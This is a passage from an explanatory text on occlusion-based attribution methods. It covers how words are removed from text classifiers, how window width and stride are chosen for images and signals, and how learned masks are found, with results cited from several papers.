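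ReCalX divides the logits by a temperature, which keeps their order and so preserves the model's predictions. This is an advantage on the intact image, because MCal and retraining can both change the prediction the user wanted explained. It is a limitation on masked images, because if black squares make the network classify a dog as a maze, ReCalX can lower its confidence in "maze" but can't restore "dog" as the top prediction.

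## Removing words from text classifiers

Text classifiers accept inputs of different lengths, so an occlusion explanation can delete a word instead of replacing it with an occlusion value. But deletion shifts the words that follow and can leave an ungrammatical sentence, so researchers have tried several other ways of hiding words.

A program splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and the network processes these embeddings much as a vision transformer processes patches. An attention mask holds a one or a zero for each token, and a zero stops other tokens from drawing on that token. The vocabulary also includes special tokens. PAD extends short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, UNK stands for anything not in the vocabulary, and MASK marks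 a blank.

MASK comes from the original training of BERT, a transformer trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Developers fine-tune BERT into a classifier by training it further on labelled texts, which normally contain no MASK tokens.

BERT splits the review sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." into ten tokens, with "great" eighth and "fun" ninth. The table shows six ways to remove "great".

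| Removal rule | What stands in eighth place | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | "fun", which moves up | the text gets shorter and later positions shift |
| Attention mask | "great", hidden from the other tokens | a gap in the positions |
| Zero vector | a list of zeros | the empty place still takes up attention |
| UNK | the embedding for unknown text | the classifier may associate rare words with a class |
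| MASK | the embedding for a blank | the token is missing from the fine-tuning texts |
| Averaging | "good", "not" and other likely words in turn | many runs, and "great" may come back |

Cutting works well here because it leaves a normal sentence, "It's also, clearly, fun." Cutting "clearly" instead would leave two commas in a row. Even when the cut leaves a normal sentence, the score compares the original review with a different, milder one, so it still depends on a reference.

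### Input marginalisation

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) used a classifier that gave a sentence from a set of film reviews a 0.979 probability of being positive. When they replaced the sentence's second comma with PAD, the probability fell to 0.890. This gives the comma a score of 2.5 on the log-odds scale that Zintgraf and colleagues used for images. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the unfamiliar input, since networks tend to be less confident about inputs unlike their training data.

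Their remedy, input marginalisation, is conditional averaging with BERT as the source of replacements:

1. Put MASK in place of the token and have BERT assign a probability to each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary.
2. Discard entries with a probability of 0.00001 or less, which leaves 791 on average.
3. Insert each remaining entry into the sentence and run the classifier.
4. Average the outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities, and compare the log odds with those of the original sentence.

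In the comma's position, BERT gives "a" a probability of 0.009 and "not" 0.002. The classifier outputs 0.977 with "a" in that position and 0.457 with "not". If the comma itself has all the remaining probability, the weighted average output is about 0.978 and the comma's score drops from 2.5 to 0.07.

Kim and colleagues compared marginalisation with two fixed replacements, UNK and "zero", on 700 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. "Zero" is entry number zero in the vocabulary, which is PAD, and its embedding need not be all zeros. The comparison used a version of the deletion metric that replaces up to 20% of the tokens with words proposed by BERT, and lower scores are better. Marginalisation scored 0.4972, UNK 0.5170 and "zero" 0.5284. Kim and colleagues left out MASK because it never appears when a classifier is trained, and they did not test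 cutting.

They also found that words with a neutral sentiment label scored 0.053 on average under marginalisation and 0.175 under PAD. We would hope for low scores on neutral words, but a method that gives every word a lower score would show the same pattern.

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on the film reviews and used it to propose replacements. In one example, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They count this as an improvement because neither word expresses an opinion. But fine-tuning on film reviews presumably makes BERT better at predicting "film", which lowers the word's score whether or not the classifier relies on it.

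### The reply in *Double Trouble*

Harbecke and Alt had proposed a similar method in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) and compared it with both UNK and cutting. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, tested whether such methods improve on cutting. They first reproduced Kim and colleagues' result on SST-2, using only BERT's ten likeliest words to save time. Then they added cutting as a competitor and ran the deletion test in two ways, once by cutting the important words and once by replacing each with BERT's first guess. They repeated this on e-SNLI, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Lower scores are better:

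| Dataset and test | Marginalisation | PAD | UNK | Cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test cuts words | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| SST-2, test uses BERT | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI, test cuts words | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |
| e-SNLI, test uses BERT | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |

Marginalisation is the best method when the test uses BERT to remove words, but when the test cuts words, cutting is the best and marginalisation is the worst. Each method does well when the test removes words the same way the method does, so neither test can show which explanation is better.

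Pham and colleagues therefore turned to other tests. They retrained classifiers on SST-2 without the words that each method ranked highest, as in ROAR, and compared accuracy in six settings. The only statistically significant difference favoured cutting, which lowered accuracy to 74.6%, compared with 76.2% for marginalisation. Cutting did better here even though the test should favour marginalisation, which picks unpredictable words, because a retrained classifier can often infer predictable ones from context.

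Cutting also agreed better overall than marginalisation with the words that people had marked as important. The gap was widest on MultiRC, a reading test with about 299 tokens per example. There, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.23 for cutting and 0.09 for marginalisation. This is weaker evidence, because people don't know which words the classifier uses. The last test replaced the weights in the classifier's final layer with random ones, which should change an explanation considerably. On SST-2, the scores changed sign for 71% of tokens under cutting and 62% under marginalisation.

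Pham and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence that marginalisation is better than cutting, which seems a fair reading of these results.

### Why BERT often restores the word

One sentence in e-SNLI reads "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff." When Pham and colleagues hid "hot", BERT gave the original word a probability of 0.9997. It gave "air" 0.9877 and "balloons" 0.9628 when they hid those words. Averaging over BERT's proposals therefore mostly restores the original word. All other replacements for "hot" have a combined probability of 0.0003, so the classifier's output can't drop by more than that, even if every one of them would reverse the prediction. The scores of all three words stayed near zero when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer.

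BERT's first guess was the original word 49% of the time on film reviews, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, with an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86. Longer texts provide more clues, which may be why marginalisation did so poorly on MultiRC. Pham and colleagues calculate that a word BERT restores with a probability of 0.81 can score at most 0.19. That limit applies when the score is the drop in probability, but they use the drop in log odds, which is 7.9 when the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.81.

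*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) defends the low scores on the grounds that a word the language model predicts with very high probability adds negligible information. As with images, a score near zero is right as a measure of information, but it would hide a classifier's dependence on the word "hot".

Pham and colleagues also question whether removing a single word does much harm. Doing so lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC. However, accuracy reflects only changes in the predicted label, while an occlusion map also records drops in probability that leave the label unchanged, such as the 0.09 drop when PAD replaced the comma in Kim and colleagues' sentence.

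Deleting words lowers accuracy more when many are deleted at once. LIME deletes about half of the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Replacing the words using BERT helped in this case. After retraining without the 30% of words that LIME ranked highest, accuracy was 70.8% with BERT's replacements and 77.5% without them (lower is better). Agreement with human highlights did not improve.

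### Five removal rules and ten random seeds

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared the removal rules. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on SST-2 and SNLI (the dataset behind e-SNLI), using ten random seeds for each combination. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Every rule removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the rule.

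The attention mask and MASK worked best. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy with zero vectors was up to 10.45 points lower than with MASK. For RoBERTa on SST-2, cutting words out was up to 4.72 points worse than using the attention mask. MASK did well even though Kim and colleagues had excluded it as unfamiliar. BERT saw MASK constantly during pretraining, which probably helps.

Averaging over words from a language model was often more than ten points worse than the best rule. In theory, this conditional averaging should give the best possible guess from the visible words. It probably did poorly because many gaps are hard to fill at once. A language model given only a fifth of a review can easily generate an opinion that the reviewer never expressed. Hase and colleagues also used only ten samples per input, although more samples did not help when they tuned the method.

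Hase and colleagues object to out-of-distribution inputs because of what determines the model's predictions on them. The usual objection is that we can't tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. They reply that for one trained model there is no ambiguity, since replacing the features changed the prediction.

Their example is a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. Hiding the only word leaves only MASK, so every explanation compares the classifier's output for the word with its output for MASK. No training example specifies the output for MASK, so it depends on the model's prior (the tendencies it has from its design and settings) and its random initial weights. Suppose two training runs both give "great" a probability of 0.95, but one gives MASK 0.5 and the other 0.9. "Great" then scores 0.45 in the first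 classifier and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

People expect an explanation to show what a model learned from its data, so Hase and colleagues call explanations that depend on the seed *socially misaligned*, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg. Their argument is convincing for the one-word classifier. In full sentences, the words left visible also constrain the output, so the seed may have much less influence. The comparison of removal rules measures accuracy and doesn't show how much explanations vary between seeds.

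### Counterfactual training

Their solution is to also train the classifier on texts with hidden words. For every text in a batch, counterfactual training adds a copy that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, with the original label. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average. Accuracy on texts with hidden words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal rules almost disappeared. With 80% of the tokens hidden, zero vectors were still 2.23 points worse than the attention mask.

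As with ROAR, the explanations then describe a retrained classifier. Retraining also changes how good the explanations appear. Hase and colleagues used random search to find a few words that would preserve the prediction on SNLI. Keeping only those words raised the standard classifier's confidence by 1.5 points on average but lowered the retrained classifier's confidence by 15.4 points.

Explanations of the standard classifier look better by that measure. Hase and colleagues reasonably conclude the opposite, because it is easier to find a fragment that pushes a classifier's confidence to an extreme when the classifier has never learned to handle fragments.

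### Soft masks and the blank DNA sequence

Zero vectors remain in use despite these results. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) explain the predictions of a transformer that identifies which organism a DNA sequence comes from. Each token is six letters of DNA. A second network, the explainer, gives each token a number between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the token's embedding by that number. A value of 0.25 shrinks the embedding to a quarter of its length without changing its direction, and a value of 0 produces the zero vector. Because the values can vary smoothly, the explainer can learn them by gradient descent.

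Berman and colleagues require a classifier to assign roughly equal probability to all classes when given a blank sequence, or one with every token masked. Their classifier failed this test because it averages the transformer's final outputs over all tokens, and a token with a zero embedding still contributes to the average. They fixed this by applying the mask again just before the averaging. Classifiers that predict from a single summary token did not need this fix.

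Equal probabilities are also a questionable target. Half of the sequences in the dataset come from eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants) and 4% from viruses. If the input contains no information, the best guess for each class's probability is its share of the dataset.

The next table shows balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, at two levels of classification.

| Input | Superkingdom (4 classes) | Genus (1,878 classes) |
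|---|---|---|
| Complete sequence | 99.1% | 71.7% |
| Soft mask | 98.4% | 69.9% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| Inverted soft mask | 46.7% | 5.7% |

The soft mask barely reduces accuracy, but rounding it lowers accuracy by 22 points for superkingdoms and 29 for genera. The classifier was evidently still using tokens that the soft mask had only partly suppressed, so a token that appears faint in the explanation may still matter a good deal. To check whether the zero vectors themselves caused the drop, Berman and colleagues extracted the unmasked stretches and classified them separately. Accuracy was similar or lower, at 70.0% and 36.3%, which suggests that much of the loss comes from missing information.

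### Large language models

Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning that they learn to predict the next token from the preceding ones. They have no practice with blanks in the middle of a text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how much this matters for Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. They tested one version fine-tuned on SST-2 and another trained to follow instructions in general. They removed 10% to 50% of the tokens, chosen by three attribution methods, and counted a text as out of distribution if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges cover the three methods:

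| Removal rule | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Attention mask | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| MASK | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| UNK | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

MASK is among the best rules for BERT but among the worst for the instruction-tuned Gemma, which was not trained to treat it as a blank. The figures for the fine-tuned version are low, but fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to odd wording, so the measure may fail to detect strange texts. Rewriting keeps the text natural, but the second model is told to change the prediction, so the rewritten text shows what could reverse the decision rather than what happens when a word is absent.

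Recent papers on large models do not agree on one method. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides words with the attention mask because deleting them would change the positions of the remaining tokens and require retokenizing the text. *Noiser* (2025) adds limited noise to the embeddings instead of removing words, and measures how much noise can be added before the prediction changes. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and claims that this avoids out-of-distribution artifacts. The results for Gemma give reason to doubt this for any model that hasn't learned what the mask token means.

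A model can learn to handle MASK, however. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that saw MASK in place of words throughout its training. The paper uses MASK as the baseline for integrated gradients, which also runs the model on mixtures of MASK and the real word that are not ordinary training inputs. Occlusion would suit such a model better because it needs only MASK itself. But the same training teaches the model to infer hidden words. Given "prepare MASK air balloons", it would probably respond much as if the word were "hot".

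## Window width and stride in images and signals

Photographs and electrical signals aren't divided into units like the words in a sentence, so the user must choose how much to hide at each step. A narrow window can leave enough evidence visible for the classifier to keep its prediction. A wide window hides several features at once and spreads their score over everything it covers, including pixels that the classifier ignores.

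### Backup evidence and joint evidence

Take an input with ten positions, all equal to 1, and hide positions by setting them to 0. The model is $f = \max(x_3, x_8)$, so its output stays at 1 as long as position 3 or position 8 is visible. A classifier that can recognise a dog by either its head or its tail behaves in much the same way. The window moves one position at a time, and each position gets the average score of the windows that covered it:

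| Width | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model uses only positions 3 and 8 of its input, and its output falls only when both are covered. Windows of width 1 to 5 never cover both, so the map is blank. At width 6, only the window over positions 3 to 8 lowers the output, so all six positions in it get a score even though the model ignores four of them. At width 8, every window covers both positions, so the whole input looks equally important.

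The map for width 6 peaks at the two positions the model uses only because they lie closer to the ends of the input, where fewer windows cover each position. Three windows cover position 3 and five cover position 5, so the single successful window counts for more at position 3. In the middle of a longer input, six windows would cover every position, and all six positions in the successful window would score 1/6.

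By contrast, hiding either input of $f = \min(x_3, x_4)$ lowers the output from 1 to 0. A window of width 1 therefore gives both positions a score of 1 and all others 0. A window of width 2 leaves these peaks in place but also gives each neighbouring position a score of 1/2. The narrowest window is best here, although it counts the joint contribution twice.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, provide a way to describe both cases. They split a model's output into independent effects, which a feature has by itself, and interaction effects, which arise only when several features are present together. Their example is a classifier for study rooms:

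$$f = 3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}.$$

With all three objects in the picture, the output is 5. Hiding the book lowers it by 5, hiding the desk by 2 and hiding the lamp by 2. These scores add up to 9 because occlusion counts the interaction between the three objects, which contributes 2 to the output, once for each object. Shapley values assign a third of the interaction to each object, so they add up to 5.

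If J(S) is the effect that belongs to a set of features S, hiding a window p removes every effect in which at least one hidden feature takes part:

$$\text{score}(p) = \sum_{S \cap p \neq \varnothing} J(S).$$

For inputs of 0 and 1, $\max(x_3, x_8)$ equals $x_3 + x_8 - x_3x_8$. Each position has an independent effect of 1, and the interaction is −1 because the second position adds nothing once the first is visible. Hiding position 3 removes both its independent effect of 1 and the interaction of −1, which cancel. The model $\min(x_3, x_4)$ equals $x_3x_4$, so its only effect is an interaction of 1, and hiding either position removes it.

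Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method should distribute each interaction exactly once, and only among the features that take part in it. A patch makes the second requirement harder to meet. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes how patch occlusion gives every feature under the patch the combined effects of all the features there.

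Interactions can also reverse the apparent meaning of a word. Suppose a review classifier outputs 1 for "the film was not bad", −3 without "not", −0.5 without "bad" and 0 without either word. Hiding one word at a time gives "not" a score of 4 and "bad" a score of 1.5. The score for "bad" is positive because the word raises the output when "not" precedes it, but without "not" it lowers the output from 0 to −3. A two-word window over "not bad" gives a score of 1, which correctly marks the phrase as positive but does not show how the two words interact.

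A patch's occlusion score and Shapley value agree in general only if the model adds the patch's contribution to that of everything else. Sarpong and Commey call occlusion an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value if the features outside the patch are independent of those inside, but statistical independence is not enough. Even if positions 3 and 8 varied independently in the data, single-position occlusion would give each a score of 0, while the Shapley value of each is 1/2.

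### Patch sizes on photographs

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of several sizes. Only the larger squares gave a map that focused on the main subject. Ancona and colleagues attribute the differences to the network's nonlinearity, which means that the effect of removing many pixels together may not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

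Ancona and colleagues tested this on a trained network, using the narrowest possible window, which replaces one input value at a time with zero. In a picture of a handwritten 0, this method gave little credit to the empty space inside the digit, whereas integrated gradients gave it a lot. (The background can't have been zero after preprocessing, or writing zeros there would have changed nothing.) They then removed pixels in the order each method ranked them. The occlusion order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Their explanation, which matches the max example, is that no single pixel in the empty space matters much while the others remain, but removing several together lowers the output.

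They also measured how well single-feature scores predict the effect of removing several features at once. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of n features and compared the sum of the scores in each set with the change in output when that set was removed. The correlation for occlusion fell as n increased in all their experiments, which covered digits, photographs and film reviews. The features in each set were scattered, so the results don't directly measure the effect of removing a square patch of the same size.

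One shallow network for film reviews avoided the general difficulty, with correlations near their maximum for almost every n. It behaved almost like a linear model, in which a word contributes the same amount in any context. Window width would matter little for such a classifier, but the classifier also couldn't treat "not bad" as a phrase.

Zintgraf and colleagues varied the window width on AlexNet, starting from a single pixel, and filled the window by conditional sampling. Removing one pixel changed the prediction measurably, although they had expected no effect. The single-pixel map was hard to read because it mixed positive and negative scores in a way that made little sense. Wider windows gave smoother maps that showed more clearly which parts of the image supported the class, but very wide windows gave blurred maps.

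They also report that the maps were not simple averages of one another. If the network just added up each pixel's contribution, a wide window's map would be a blurred copy of the single-pixel map, so the wider windows must have picked up effects that single pixels did not show. But part of the difference may come from how the occluded pixels were filled in. A pixel is easy to predict from the 24 pixels around it, while the centre of a wide window is much harder to predict from a two-pixel border. Widening the window therefore also removes more information per pixel.

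Zintgraf and colleagues chose 10 by 10 pixels for photographs as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a gradient-based attribution method, compares squares 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide on a picture of a tiger cat and chooses 35 for the same reason. The 35-pixel square covers about twelve times the area of the 10-pixel one. The networks and fillings may justify different widths, but sharpness and smoothness describe how a map looks, not whether it matches what the classifier uses.

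The occlusion value complicates these comparisons because a larger constant patch is also a stronger artificial shape. A grey square three pixels wide could pass for noise, but one 45 pixels wide looks like an object with four corners. Agarwal and Nguyen's 53-pixel grey patch changed the class probability even when it lay outside the object. A score may therefore rise with width because of lost evidence, the growing shape or both. Repeating each width on background that should not matter would give a rough estimate of the shape's effect. The relation can reverse when many patches are occluded at once, since Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large patches.

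### What a smaller stride adds

Overlapping windows make a map look more precise than it is. Suppose a single pixel determines the output, so that every window covering it has the same score D. With a window of w by w pixels and a stride of one, $w^2$ windows cover that pixel. A pixel that lies a columns and b rows away shares some of those windows, and its average score is

$$D\left(1-\frac{a}{w}\right)\left(1-\frac{b}{w}\right) \quad \text{for } a, b < w.$$

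A single important pixel appears in the map as a blob 2w − 1 pixels wide, which is 19 pixels for a 10-pixel window and 69 for a 35-pixel window. A small stride makes the blob smoother and locates its peak but does not make the blob smaller. Two important pixels less than a window apart may merge into one patch of colour.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) show the effect in *SAM* with a photograph of a burning match. ResNet-50 labelled it "match stick" with a probability of 0.535, and the red area over the flame grew with the size of the sliding patch. By the formula above, the area would grow even if the network relied on the same few pixels at every patch size, so its size is a poor guide to how much of the flame the network relies on.

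Bansal and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on 1,735 images and found that many individual maps changed considerably with the settings. This sensitivity did not show up in accuracy scores averaged over the dataset. A width that does well on average may still produce a misleading map for a particular image.

Increasing the stride saves computation but skips some window positions. In the max example with a width of 6, a stride of 2 tests the window over positions 3 to 8, but a stride of 3 tests only the windows over positions 1 to 6 and 4 to 9, so the map is blank. If the stride is larger than the window, some pixels are never hidden. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), which explains face-recognition and related models, therefore uses smaller strides with smaller patches. Halving both the width and the stride roughly quadruples the number of runs.

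Programs also differ in how they combine overlapping windows. The version that Qiu and colleagues describe sums the scores of all windows that cover a pixel, while others average them. With a stride of one, a pixel away from the border receives the sum of 100 scores from a 10-pixel window and 1,225 from a 35-pixel window. Summed maps also tend to fade near the border, where fewer windows overlap. Averaging avoids both problems but gives each window near the border more weight, as in the max example.

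Other methods save runs by choosing where to place the window. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) points out that an exhaustive scan repeatedly covers uninteresting regions. It instead uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial based on the results so far. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, draw positions at random, with higher odds where the output's gradient is large, and discard windows that overlap heavily. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes and can be close to zero where evidence is redundant, so this sampling could miss evidence that a wide window is supposed to catch.

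### Brain signals and particle pulses

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, used occlusion on a classifier that detects depression from electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of electrical activity on the scalp. The recordings came from 70 patients and 70 healthy people. Each input was a two-second segment with 19 channels, one per electrode, and 400 samples per channel. The occlusion window set 50 samples (a quarter of a second) of one channel to zero and moved 25 samples at a time, which gives 15 positions per channel and 285 per segment.

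They chose this width because a longer window could obscure where the relevant activity lies, and a shorter one might not disturb patterns that extend over time. These are sensible reasons to avoid very long or very short windows, but they do not favour 50 samples over 30 or 100, and the paper compares no other width. They chose overlapping windows to avoid abrupt changes between neighbouring scores.

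A quarter-second window holds two and a half cycles of a 10-hertz brain rhythm, one cycle at 4 hertz, and less than one at the lower frequencies of the delta band. By the one-cycle rule from the study of mains electricity, it is too short for those lower frequencies. Two other attribution methods in the depression study linked delta activity to the predictions of depression. A rhythm that lasts throughout the segment also remains visible in the other seven eighths of the channel, and possibly in neighbouring channels. Low scores would then show only that the network had other evidence to use.

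Šarčević and Frid found that attributions over time were unstable and showed no consistent short-term patterns, so they averaged the absolute scores over time and ranked the channels. Averaging makes the result depend much less on where each window lies. The window width could still affect the ranking. For example, if one channel carried a brief event and another a continuous rhythm, a short window would hide the whole event but only a small part of the rhythm.

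The shape of the occluded signal had a more visible effect in a particle detector. Dimitrova, Kozhuharov and Petkov (2025), in *Development and Explainability of Models for Machine-Learning-Based Reconstruction of Signals*, studied a network that estimates when pulses arrive and how high they are. The network is not a classifier, so they measured the rise in its squared error instead of a drop in class probability. Each signal has 1,024 values, one per nanosecond, and up to five pulses that rise quickly and fall slowly. Dimitrova et al. set 18 consecutive values to zero and moved this window along the signal.

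The error rose sharply when the window hid the start of a pulse and rose again when it hid the region around the maximum. The pattern was similar for three window lengths. The curve showed more detail with longer windows, the opposite of the blur that Zintgraf and colleagues saw in photographs.

The curve could be this stable even if it measured more than lost information. When the window ended partway through a pulse, the signal jumped from zero back to its normal level, and the network's output contained a fake pulse there. The fake pulse was smaller when the jump was further from the pulse's maximum, so part of the error curve follows the height of the signal at the window's edge. Windows of every length have such an edge, so this artifact could have helped keep the curves similar.

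Dimitrova and colleagues also hid the entire signal and revealed it one value at a time. When the rise and a few values near the maximum were visible, the network placed a pulse at the right time but made it much too small. This procedure requires no window width, but it still requires an occlusion value and an order for revealing the values.

A similar approach works for telescope images. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021) examines classifiers that look for galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. It treats the effect of a single pixel as negligible and instead hides rings five pixels wide at different distances from the centre, as well as discs of increasing size. Rings suit this task because the bent light often forms arcs around the lensing galaxy. However, a ring at a radius of 50 pixels covers about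 ten times as many pixels as one at a radius of 5, so a larger effect further out could partly reflect the larger area.

### When width matters little

Window width has little effect on where the peaks fall when separate pieces of evidence contribute independently and lie far apart, or when the classifier needs every piece, as in the min example. A wider window then mostly blurs the map. *Canonical Saliency Maps* reports this effect for one face, where larger patches made the map fuzzier but left the general pattern unchanged. The comparison was visual and used a single image, so other faces and models may behave differently.

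The detector pulses probably belong here too. Each pulse has only one start, so the signal has no second copy to replace it. Between pulses the signal is close to zero, so writing zeros there changes almost nothing at any width. Photographs, by contrast, often contain redundant evidence, such as a second eye or another wheel, so the score of one part can stay low until the window is wide enough to cover the duplicate too.

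### Maps at several widths

The obvious remedy is to compute maps at several widths and display them side by side, so the reader can see which peaks persist. This need not take much more computation if the stride grows with the window. On a 224-pixel image, a 10-pixel window with a stride of 5 takes 1,849 runs. A 35-pixel window with a stride of 17 and a 90-pixel window with a stride of 45 together add only 153. For brain scans, Zintgraf and colleagues suggest an interactive display in which clinicians can change the patch size, because different sizes may give different insights.

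Merging them into one map is harder, because the scores at different widths refer to different amounts of hidden input:

- Averaging the raw scores usually favours wide windows, which hide more. In the max example, averaging widths 1 to 8 gives positions 3 and 8 a score of 0.25 and the ignored positions between them 0.21 to 0.22.
- Dividing each score by the window's area is fair if the contributions add up. In the min example, however, it makes a window of width 6 look six times weaker than a single position, although both remove the entire output.
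- Scaling every map to the same maximum gives a map of noise as much weight as a map of real effects, and a blank map has no maximum to scale.
- Taking the highest score at any width marks all ten positions in the max example with a 1.

The raw window scores are more useful than any of these mixtures. A user can compare a wide window's score with the sum of the scores of the narrow windows that fill it. If the two are equal, the contributions add up across the narrow windows. A wide-window score above the sum suggests backup evidence, as in the max example, where the wide window scores 1 and the sum is 0. A score below the sum suggests evidence that works jointly, as in the min example, where the wide window scores 1 and the sum is 2. Real images can contain both kinds of evidence, and their effects on the comparison may cancel. A constant patch may also disturb the comparison because its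 shape changes with its size.

Even testing every window width can fail to show which positions a model uses. Consider a second model, $\max(x_3, x_5, x_8)$, which also uses position 5. Any contiguous window that covers positions 3 and 8 also covers position 5, so the two models respond identically to every window of every width. No way of combining the window scores can show whether position 5 matters.

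Hiding several separate positions at once can reveal it. RISE hides random cells of a grid and scores each position by the model's average output over the masks that leave it visible. If every position is hidden half of the time, positions 3 and 8 score 1 for the first model and all others score 3/4. For the second model, positions 3, 5 and 8 score 1, and the positions that don't affect the output score 7/8.

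RISE requires choosing a grid size instead of a window width. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) found that grids with fewer than six cells per side quickly gave stable but coarse maps, while grids with more than twelve gave noisy maps unless the method used more than 10,000 masks. Smaller cells also make a single mask less likely to hide a whole feature. With half of the cells hidden, a feature that fills one cell is hidden in half of the masks, but a feature that spans nine cells is fully hidden in only one mask out of 512. Hiding this much of the image can also make the classifier predict mazes and crossword puzzles, as Jain and colleagues found when they blacked out half of each photograph.

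## Searching for regions of free shape

A sliding window hides one rectangle of fixed size and shape at a time. It can't hide a bicycle's frame without also hiding the street visible through it, or a dog's head and tail together without hiding everything between them. To hide only the evidence, the region must be free to take any shape. Nobody knows that shape in advance, so an algorithm has to search for it.

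### Learned masks

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, gave every pixel u its own mask value m(u) between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible). Values in between hide a pixel partly. They filled the hidden pixels in three ways:

- *Constant*: the new pixel is $m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu_0$, where $\mu_0$ is an average colour.
- *Noise*: the formula is the same, with a separate random value for each pixel in place of $\mu_0$.
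- *Blur*: a weighted average of the surroundings replaces the pixel. The weights follow a bell curve whose standard deviation grows from zero for a visible pixel to $\sigma_0 = 10$ pixels for a hidden one.

(The paper's printed formula for blur has the strongest blur at m = 1, the reverse of the other two, which must be a slip.)

With $\Phi(x; m)$ for the altered image and $f_c$ for the probability of the class, the search minimises

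$$\lambda \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big) + f_c\big(\Phi(x; m)\big).$$

The first term adds λ for every hidden pixel, and the second falls as the classifier's confidence falls. Fong and Vedaldi call minimizing the sum of these terms the deletion game. In the preservation game, the goal is to find the smallest visible region that keeps the probability high, which is also the aim of FIDO with its generated content. Because the altered image changes smoothly with the mask, gradient descent can adjust every mask value in the direction that lowers the total, improving the whole mask in about 300 small steps. Unlike plain occlusion, this requires the network's gradients.

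The model $\max(x_3, x_8)$ from the previous section shows the advantage of a free shape. The objective being minimized is 1, the full output, when nothing is hidden, and 2λ when positions 3 and 8 are set to zero. The best mask therefore hides exactly those two positions for any λ below 1/2. A free mask also finds position 5 in $\max(x_3, x_5, x_8)$, which no contiguous window could detect, but only if λ is below 1/3. At λ = 0.4 the mask is right for the first model but blank for the second, which is the same failure that a window that is too narrow produces.

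Each game can also miss a position that affects the output. For $\min(x_3, x_4)$, hiding one position brings the output to zero, so the deletion mask marks only one of the two. For $\max(x_3, x_8)$, the preservation mask keeps only one of the two. In both cases, the choice depends on where the search starts.

### Swirls on a coffee cup

When Fong and Vedaldi let every pixel vary freely, the masks often made no sense. In a photograph of a cup, the mask had fine swirls along the rim, and the network no longer recognised the cup. In another photograph, the mask should have hidden a pole, but it had sharp shapes in the sky instead.

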